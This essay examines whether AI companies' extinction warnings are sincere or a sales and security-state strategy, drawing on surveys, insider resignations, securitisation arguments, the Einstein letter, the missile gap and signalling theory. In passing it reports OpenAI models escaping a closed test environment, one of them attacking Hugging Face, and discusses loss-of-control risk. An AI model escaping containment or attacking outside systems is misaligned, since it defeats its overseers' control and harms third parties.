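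A second survey from 2024 gives a very different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. The survey asked them to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and hype (5%) all ranked higher. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

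Both results can be accurate. The two surveys recruited different researchers, and respondents are more likely to think of extinction when asked for its probability than when asked an open question. Still, it is strange to think that AI has a one in ten chance of ending or crippling humanity and to worry more about fake news. Many of the researchers who gave such numbers may have been unsure of them, or had a distant future in mind.

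The surveys show that many people with no AI company to promote take the possibility of human extinction or disempowerment seriously, so the companies cannot have invented the fear. But neither survey shows that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A professor who gives a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future is much less alarmed.

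Both surveys are also two years old, and opinion has probably moved. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at companies and universities, 20 of whom called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

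Alexander also points to the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began campaigning about the dangers of AI in 2023. Alexander describes them as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which is misleading in Hinton's case, since he worked for Google until that year and left to speak freely. Bengio is the better example of an independent expert. The third laureate, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander notes that he now runs a $3 billion AI company. That should not count for much against LeCun's view, because Dario Amodei, whose sincerity Alexander is defending, also runs an AI company, Anthropic.

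### People who gave up money

Some people have left AI companies to warn about them, at a likely cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He then founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity too.

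In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hubinger publicly agreed and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

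These statements came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". A blunder seems more likely, because a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to plan for a senior employee to announce that it doesn't know how to control what it is building. Coxon's resignation is even harder to explain as marketing, since he attacked the company even though he had reason to want its shares to rise.

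Resignations are better evidence of what the people who resign believe than of what their former employers believe. Kokotajlo and Coxon clearly believed what they said, and Coxon vouched for the beliefs of former colleagues, but neither can prove what a chief executive believes. Researchers who aren't worried also have no reason to leave with a public statement, so the people who do are not a fair sample of the staff.

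A large audience also doesn't make a warning more credible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, while a similar resignation from Anthropic by Mrinank Sharma in February had reached about a million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres. He also cites research on cascades, which can spread true claims as easily as false ones because people come to find a claim plausible when they keep encountering it.

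Some people have also been both insiders and outsiders. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left, quit OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe, and joined OpenAI's board in the week of Coxon's resignation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had been saying similar things for years as an outsider. It would be odd to treat those earlier warnings as sincere and this one as advertising because he had joined the board.

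### Before the companies existed

Amodei has one of the longest records of discussing these risks. On 27 October 2013 he took part in a discussion of superintelligence risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. The transcript runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In July 2017, when he was at OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he worked mainly on safety. He worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead of one another, and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

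Amodei also tried to address the danger by hiring Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics in 2017. Alexander cites a New Yorker account in which Hedley proposed to the company's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which might eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If the account is accurate, one senior person at OpenAI treated the danger as a reason to cooperate with competitors while another cared mostly about beating them, and outsiders could not tell which of them had shaped the wording of the company's warnings.

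Sam Altman's early warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than Amodei's remarks of 2013, when Amodei had nothing to sell. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he helped found OpenAI later that year, and the company presented itself as a safer way to develop AI, so the fear was part of its appeal to donors and engineers from the start.

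Other people held these fears long before any of the companies existed. In testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said the idea that these concerns are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because they go back decades. Krueger conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

However, an early belief that superintelligence could be dangerous doesn't confirm a later claim about a particular model. Nothing Amodei said in 2013 helps anyone judge whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could assist with parts of biological weapons development, as Anthropic suggested in 2025. Judging that requires tests of the model. Sincere fear may even make a person less reliable on such questions. Alexander, defending Amodei, describes him at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the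 company's work was too dangerous to release. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, which expressed a fear that Altman now calls misplaced. Someone like that is unlikely to be lying but may well warn too early. That would support premise 5, that the warnings go beyond the evidence, without implying dishonesty.

Journalists who rely on what insiders tell them have the same difficulty. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) answers the charge of hype by saying that its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who sounded "increasingly spooked". It also says the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". The reporting is good evidence of how those people feel, but much weaker evidence of what the unreleased models can do.

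### Executives who play the danger down

Most heads of the largest technology companies play down the dangers of AI, though they should be eager to warn of extinction if such warnings helped their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the fear of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia told The New Yorker that he had never worried about the technology at all. Nvidia's value nevertheless rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that a company can make an enormous amount of money from AI without warning of catastrophe.

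The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled company leaders' statements up to November 2025, and they show the same division. Anthropic's leaders regularly warn of extreme risks, OpenAI's sometimes do, and Meta's rarely do. Meta's president of global affairs compared the discussion to a "moral panic". Elon Musk, who called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, is the main exception among the heads of very large companies.

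Mark Zuckerberg seems to have regarded warnings of AI catastrophe as bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Elon Musk in 2014 and urged him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI.

Critics could reply that the companies have different commercial needs. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large, profitable businesses that a public panic might damage, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have little besides AI and need investors, customers and governments to believe that it will change the world. That would explain much of the pattern, but not the difference within Google. According to the institute's record, Demis Hassabis and other leaders of Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks, while Google's leadership does not. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Google's chief executive,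 Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Hassabis and Pichai work for the same shareholders, so a difference in belief seems at least as good an explanation as a difference in commercial need, although they also have different jobs and audiences.

Altman's warnings have softened. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", but by 2025 he was writing that life after the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind. But if he had believed that frightening people won state support, he would probably have kept doing it, since OpenAI was seeking more favours from Washington than ever. It seems more likely that he came to see the warnings as a liability once real regulation was possible.

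Coxon says that many other leaders express more fear in private than in the press, where they try to sound sensible. If he is right, the companies understate their fear of extinction in public, which is the opposite of threat inflation.

AI companies that sincerely fear catastrophe still choose which fears to publicise, and they can choose with an audience in mind. The future risks that Kayser-Bril says flood public debate could all be real. Anthropic's advice to the White House in March 2025 concentrated on dangers that security officials already understand. Anthropic could have believed every word and still have left out its staff's worst fears. Most of Alexander's evidence does not refute this version of premise 4, because it concerns what people believe, not which of their beliefs they publicise.

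Events after Coxon's resignation give some support to Alexander's claim that a plot would be foolish. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. A company hoping for contracts and light regulation would not have wanted either. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and a warning that backfires with voters may still persuade a defence ministry of the company's value.

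A company may also risk little by asking for a slowdown if the government is sure to refuse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reply: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Given that answer, a company could ask for a slowdown, gain a reputation for responsibility and carry on as before.

### Building what they fear

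The strongest argument against sincerity is that people who believed these warnings would not build the technology. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in 2023, organised a new statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said it warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally.

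Withdrawing its promise to stop work unilaterally damages Anthropic's credibility more than continuing that work does. The promise would have shown how much business the company was willing to lose because of its fears, and Anthropic withdrew it while its warnings were becoming more urgent.

Anthropic's standing defence is that if it stopped alone, it would hand power to adversaries and lose its influence over the rules. Amodei now asks for a coordinated slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment.

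Suppose an executive sincerely believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% if careless rivals lead, 15% if the executive's own company is among the leaders, and 2% if everyone slows down together. The executive would then campaign for a joint slowdown but keep building until others agreed to one. Krueger similarly calls the chief executives "desperate" and says they want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe anything can.

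The trouble with the 15% is that it depends on the executive's opinion of their own company, and the head of every competing company can think just as highly of theirs. If they all act on that opinion, each adds another competitor to the race, and the risk may rise for everyone. This is close to the arms race that Amodei described in 2017, a few years before he and others left OpenAI to found a competitor.

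So the objection is strong against Anthropic's judgement but much weaker against its honesty. Coxon left because he thought the company was sincere about the danger and reckless in facing it. Even Cal Newport, one of the harshest critics of continuing to build AI, does not accuse the companies of putting on an act to make money. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he says that they are "acting outside market interest", probably under the influence of "an unsettling ideology", and that they describe their own tools as weapons.

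Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* calls the warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction". People often believe what it suits them to believe, and an executive who thinks that AI is terribly dangerous but safest in the company's own hands has little reason to separate the two motives. The executive's motives also don't show whether the danger is real. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that chief executives' work may be dangerous even if they are exploiting the fear, and that people should examine the technology instead of the press releases.

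## The view that true warnings can still bring in the security state

Someone can believe that warnings about AI draw governments in without believing that companies intended this. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank who writes about the politics of AI, holds roughly this view. In *Locked Down* (August 2026), he argues that the dangers are real, that states seek control of any technology this powerful, and that developers accept state control partly because their own products frighten them.

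Leicht starts from the state's monopoly on violence. Early nation states disarmed the warlords and aristocrats who kept private forces, and later governments took charge of tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He thinks frontier AI now threatens that monopoly. One of his examples is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He expects AI to gain comparable abilities in biology, and these abilities to eventually reach models that people can run at home.

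Security officials will ask whether someone could steal a model or get around its safeguards. An honest company can only answer that few attempts will succeed, or that success will take time. Leicht thinks the questions are fair and doubts that such answers will satisfy an intelligence official.

Governments can also enforce controls on AI more easily than on some earlier technologies. They failed to contain strong encryption because it was so hard to locate and restrict. Frontier AI, by contrast, depends on large data centres, nervous investors and official goodwill, and a government could use its own AI to watch for anyone trying to catch up.

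Developers have so far complied with official requests that had no legal backing. They fear that refusal would provoke harsher measures, but Leicht thinks they are also "increasingly alarmed about the security implications of their own products". The government also depends on the companies, since it would lose a strategic lead and a stock market boom if they failed. Leicht expects government pressure on developers to become routine. Under a 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency helps to decide which models count as sensitive, and the government can see them before anyone else. Officials could delay a release by taking longer over their tests, without having to forbid it.

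This supports premise 3 of the advertisement argument, except that the patronage limits the companies' freedom to sell. A company that wanted only the patronage would have to be careful not to sound too frightening.

Leicht puts more weight on incidents than on developers' statements. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, he traces Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's role in AI policy to banks that contacted the Treasury with worries about cyberattacks. If that is right, Bessent got involved to protect banks, without first concluding that AI would make a good weapon. Leicht also says that Anthropic's predictions annoy people, but "that doesn't necessarily make the predictions wrong".

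A November 2025 essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, warned of developers who "overplay their strategic indispensability". He can therefore accept that companies exaggerate their importance and still think they describe the dangers fairly.

### Leicht's change of mind

In March 2025, Leicht argued that a takeover of AI by the security state was not inevitable. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* pointed out that military AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses. Private investors were already paying for rapid progress, so the state had less to contribute than it had with the atomic bomb.

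Leicht then asked who gained from predicting a takeover anyway. Leading developers could build ties with the government that newcomers could not match. Companies that sold AI to the military could impress their investors. Safety advocates could hope that Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. Other people would then rewrite their own proposals in the language of security to avoid being left out. Money and attention would follow, which would help bring about the predicted takeover.

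Warnings can bring in the security state without anyone lying. But Leicht thought developers' motives went beyond honest concern, so in 2025 he accepted part of premise 4, that developers know what they stand to gain and that this knowledge affects what they say.

By August 2026 Leicht was writing of state control that "this will happen". He had good reason to change his mind, because the models had become far more capable and the government had begun to intervene in their release. Still, by the standard of his earlier essay, the later one could help bring about what it predicts. His forecast is also hard to refute, because he expects officials to overreach, retreat halfway and keep some of the new power, so both an intervention and its partial reversal would fit. A few years without lasting growth in government control would count against it.

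### Checks on concentrated power

Critics usually use "securitisation" as an accusation. Leicht replies that it is "not just a pejorative for a technology with actual national security risks". If a model can help someone design a pathogen, keeping the model from terrorists is a normal task for a security agency.

His worry is that secrecy feeds on itself. Once an agency classifies what it knows about a model, it can argue that only people with access to the secrets are competent to make decisions. Outside experts then have no way to show that the agency is wrong. He proposes several ways to spread the power around:

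- Civilian agencies should stay involved, because they are easier for politicians to oversee.
- Congress should pass a law soon. Leicht favours the FRONTIER Act, and fears that a law written after a disaster would hand more power to the president, as he thinks the PATRIOT Act did.
- Independent evaluators should become better at testing models than the National Security Agency is, so that officials cannot claim a monopoly on expertise.
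- Whistleblowers need protection, including those who work on joint projects between developers and the military.
- An investigative body should establish what happened after an AI incident. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about accidents but does not regulate.

Leicht admits that none of this would stop a determined government. He is counting on officials who don't want the job of running AI policy and would be glad to share it. The evaluators also depend on access to the models, which either the companies or the government can withhold.

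### Warnings meant to bring the government in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, also expects state control, but he wants it to come sooner, while Leicht wants to limit it. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will be running some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expects frightening demonstrations to lead up to this, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons. The companies might stay private and work with the Pentagon as Boeing does.

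Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive". But in the same chapter he argues that no startup could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command something so powerful. He concludes that, of the available options, "The Project is the only sane one". He would count a warning that alarmed Washington into action as a success.

The argument depends heavily on AI developing quickly, and Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation might be appropriate if it developed more slowly. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an AI investment firm. By December 2026 the government had become much more involved in AI, as he predicted,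 but the leading developers were still separate, competing companies.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want governments to see AI through "a national security lens", but they reject a Manhattan Project for AI. Satellites could easily spot the site, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. China might sabotage the project rather than accept permanent inferiority. The paper proposes that the great powers deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project that seeks dominance. Governments would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete in other ways.

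They dismiss a voluntary pause because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". This is very close to the critics' claim that a hazard attracts buyers, and Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the 2023 extinction statement, is among those making it. He and his co-authors present this demand as an obstacle to safety, not as a way to advertise AI. Still, their argument shows that some people who warn about AI understand how a defence ministry may hear them.

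Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that fear alone would make governments careful. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They think officials in a race for superintelligence might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

### The case for ordinary politics

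Others accept that the risks may be real but still want to keep the security state out where possible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that some government texts named adversaries while others described risks to manage. They would like AI policy to move towards ordinary politics, in which a government weighs a danger against other things people want.

To compare the government texts, they labelled passages by theme. In a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, military themes account for 10.67% of the labels and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures are 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report mentions China 696 times. These are only two documents, written for different purposes, but they suggest that a warning's effect may depend on which office receives it.

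Many useful rules can be justified without an emergency. Biden's order required developers to report on how they trained and tested their largest models, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with normal practice in the drug and aviation industries. But they think registering and controlling every model above a certain level of ability would probably be impossible without securitization.

They also concede that national security can serve everyone. States gave up biological weapons programmes for their own security before they negotiated the treaty banning the weapons. If the United States made companies protect their models from Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for criminals to steal.

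The main disagreement with Leicht is about whether ordinary politics can act in time. The American record by mid-2026 was discouraging. RUSI describes that year's executive order and export controls as moving the question of who may use frontier models out of open politics. A commentary in Just Security argues that the Trump administration was so focused on beating China that it never seriously considered common-sense regulation, which left it dependent on Anthropic and exposed to it. Leicht told ChinaTalk that officials who ignore a growing problem tend to overreact when they no longer can. If so, ordinary laws passed early are among the best defences against emergency measures later, so the two positions are closer than they look.

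### How the US, the EU and China write about safety

Governments outside the United States have heard the same warnings and built different institutions. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025 in the United States, the European Union and China to see whether shared words such as "safety" meant the same thing in each place.

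Their software moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair of terms, *x* and *y*, with this formula:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂ P(*x*, *y*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also measured which terms had the strongest links to other well-connected terms, and took those terms as signs of how each government exercises its power.

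| Texts | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Among the most influential terms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, with approved inspectors checking the paperwork. In their reading, the United States treats it as a system whose failures each sector must manage, and China as a service that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so one policy can more easily cover both.

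The European result is fairly solid, because "health" appears in hundreds of windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" appear in only 15 windows each, which makes the American result fragile. A single use of a word produces 15 windows, so both scores may come from one sentence.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe what governments intend, which may differ from what officials do. Trump revoked their named American example, Biden's executive order, in January 2025, and the study ends before the interventions of 2026. It does not test whether warnings caused any of these policies. But the broad contrast fits what is known of the three systems, and it counts against any simple rule that talk of danger leads to military patronage, since in Europe such talk helped to produce a great deal of certification.

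### Einstein's letter

Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, was a sincere warning, and it helped to start a weapons programme. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner first approached Einstein, who knew the Queen of Belgium, because they wanted to keep uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. That plan grew into the letter to Roosevelt.

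Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, opened by saying that uranium might become "a new and important source of energy". He then warned that the research might lead to powerful bombs and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*. The economist Alexander Sachs helped to write the letter and delivered it on 11 October, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. The letter recommended quick action to advance American nuclear research. Like Anthropic's submission of March 2025, it combined a benefit, a danger and a request.

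The government responded slowly. A committee on uranium met on 21 October 1939, but Aschenbrenner notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, worth about $135,000 today. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. According to a timeline published by The Spokesman-Review, Roosevelt approved a plan to build the bomb on 9 October 1941, nearly two years after Sachs delivered the letter. The Manhattan Project eventually cost 0.4% of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

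Einstein and Szilard's letter was right about the physics but much less accurate about the German threat. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter vital to the American effort, but says that the German programme never came remotely close to a bomb. Einstein and Szilard also lost control of what followed. The FBI refused Einstein a security clearance in July 1940, according to The Spokesman-Review, and by 1945 Szilard was drafting a petition because he feared how the United States would use the bomb.

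The case of Einstein and Szilard's letter shows that a state can build a weapon after an honest and largely accurate warning, so military interest in AI is not evidence that AI companies are lying. It can't show how often this happens, because people remember the letter for what came after it and forget warnings that officials ignored. It also doesn't show that the letter was enough by itself, given the two-year delay and the British report. Einstein and Szilard wanted the government to act, but they did not foresee that their own side would use a bomb after the German danger had passed.

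### The missile gap

Less than two decades later, a false alarm also helped to increase American military spending. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket developed to carry nuclear weapons between continents. The next month an advisory panel, the Gaither committee, urged President Eisenhower to spend about $44 billion more on defence over five years, most of it on fallout shelters. He rejected most of the advice. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" one of his themes in the 1960 presidential campaign.

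The gap was in America's favour. In June 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. They cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in September, after studying new satellite photographs.

By then the alarm had affected policy. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but in March Kennedy still asked Congress to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes. The US government's historical budget tables put national defence spending at $48.1 billion in fiscal year 1960 and $52.3 billion in 1962, a rise of about 9% before inflation. Alarm about the gap cannot explain all of the rise, because Kennedy requested another $3.25 billion in July 1961 in response to the Berlin crisis.

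Many of the people who raised the alarm probably believed it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles, and American spy planes stopped flying over the Soviet Union after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. But the highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which would operate many of the new American missiles, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Each service seems to have believed what suited its budget. This kind of bias is more common than deliberate deceit and can do as much damage.

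Government spending after a warning therefore does not prove that the warning was true. The missile gap is not evidence either way about whether AI is dangerous, and it differs from most capability warnings because the alarm was about a rival's weapons, which Americans could not inspect. It is more like the claims about Chinese progress in OpenAI's letter of March 2025 than a developer's warning about its own model, which officials can ask to test.

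## What can be inferred from a warning

Before satellite photographs settled the argument about Soviet missiles, officials had to judge claims made by people who stood to gain from being believed. An official who hears a capability warning from a frontier developer starts in much the same position. Premise 2 of the advertisement argument is that officials read such a warning as evidence of value as well as hazard. Whether they would be right depends largely on how likely the developer would be to give the same warning if the ability did not exist.

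### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Such talk can still be informative. A taxi driver, for example, believes the address a passenger gives because both want to reach the same place. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything. If one can gain only at the other's expense, the listener learns nothing useful.

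*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who makes a statement to a receiver, whose response affects them both. When their interests only partly align, the sender divides the possibilities into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in.

Their standard example applies easily to AI policy. Suppose a model's danger could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants a response that matches the danger exactly, and the developer wants one 0.1 higher. If the official believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1. The official would learn to subtract it, and the developer would add more, until the figures no longer conveyed anything about the danger.

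A less precise statement can still be credible. Suppose the developer says "low" if the danger is under 0.3 and "high" if it is over, and the official responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.2 would like a response of 0.3. Saying "high" would bring 0.65, which is much too strong, so the developer truthfully says "low". If developers wanted a response 0.25 or more above the truth, even "low" and "high" would not be credible, and the official should ignore whatever they said.

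A developer's warning is therefore more credible if the developer has reason to fear that the government will overreact. A company that wanted state support and expected nothing else from the state would always say the danger was high. If support comes with state control, as Leicht expects, a company can lose by overstating the danger, so its warnings become somewhat easier to believe. Warnings were probably least credible when the government seemed unlikely to regulate no matter what companies said.

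Companies can also speak to several audiences at once. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that AI strengthens national security and that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems, so the piece could encourage both regulators and generals.

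*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines how governments and companies can show what they intend to do with AI. It uses the term "multivalent signaling" for sending more than one signal, and warns that officials may misread signals if they lack the background to assess what a technology can do.

### How far a warning should move an official

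Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an official should learn from a warning:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the warning if the capability is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

The prior odds are the official's odds before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In an example with invented numbers, an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's new model has a dangerous ability. Developers whose models have the ability warn about it 90% of the time, and developers whose models lack it warn 60% of the time. Out of 100 such developers, 30 have models with the ability, and 27 of those developers warn about it. Of the other 70, 42 also warn. So 27 of the 69 warnings are true, and the official's belief should rise from 30% to only about 39%.

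The official can use the formula without knowing anyone's motives. The 42 false warnings could come from cynics, from anxious people who fear the worst about every model, or from careful people whose tests were poor. False warnings from any of these groups make a warning less informative. Showing that executives are sincere would therefore not be enough to show that their warnings are reliable, because sincere people can give many false warnings.

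Silence would be more informative than the warning in this example. Only 3 of the 30 developers with the ability say nothing, compared with 28 of the 70 without it, so silence should lower the official's belief that a developer has the ability to about 10%. But some companies warn more often than others. Meta's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks, so a warning from them would be much more informative than their silence. Anthropic's leaders warn often, so silence from them would be much more informative than another warning.

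Repeated warnings can easily mislead an official. If one company gives five warnings and the official treats them as five independent pieces of evidence, the official's belief rises from 30% to about 76%. Treating them as independent would be a mistake, because the company probably gave all five for the same reason, good or bad.

Still, a 39% chance that a company has a tool for breaking into foreign networks is high enough for an intelligence agency to contact that company. Premise 2 can be true in this modest sense even if officials are sceptical. They would agree to a meeting because of the warning, but a sensible official would want much more evidence before signing a contract.

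### When actions cost something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can persuade people who would not believe words. Employers in his model can't see which applicants are able, but they can see who has a degree. If a degree adds 1 unit to a worker's pay, and earning it takes effort equivalent to 0.75 units of pay for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one, only able workers gain from studying. Employers can therefore trust the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* applies the same reasoning to economic sanctions. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so a country that doesn't care much about a dispute won't impose them.

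A costly signal is an action that an insincere or less capable speaker would lose too much by imitating. A frontier developer might send one by delaying a profitable model. The calculations below again use invented numbers, and all start from a belief of 30%.

| What the official sees | Chance if the ability is real | Chance if it is not | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90% | 60% | 39% |
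| A costly delay | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| A delay that also brings useful publicity | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| A positive result in an independent test | 90% | 5% | 89% |

The delay is strong evidence only if developers without the ability rarely imitate it. If delaying also brings admiring headlines, more of them will imitate it, and the belief that a developer has the ability reaches 46%, not much higher than after the warning alone. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much more the company lost by delaying than it gained.

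Delays also differ from Spence's degree. A degree is easier for able people to earn, but a company with a mediocre model loses less revenue by holding it back, since the model would have sold badly anyway. Developers with dangerous models may still delay more often, because they have more to fear from a disaster or a lawsuit. But some developers will delay harmless models by mistake, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

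The timing of a company's costs also matters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, distinguishes four ways to gain credibility through costs, and Imbrie and colleagues use the same four. A sender can bear an upfront cost that it never recovers, bear an upfront cost that it partly recovers later, bear continuing costs, or make a promise that will be costly to break.

Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, which it dropped in February 2026, was a promise of this last kind. The company still listed on the stock market in November, so breaking the promise does not seem to have hurt it much. An official should give little weight to similar promises unless someone else can enforce them.

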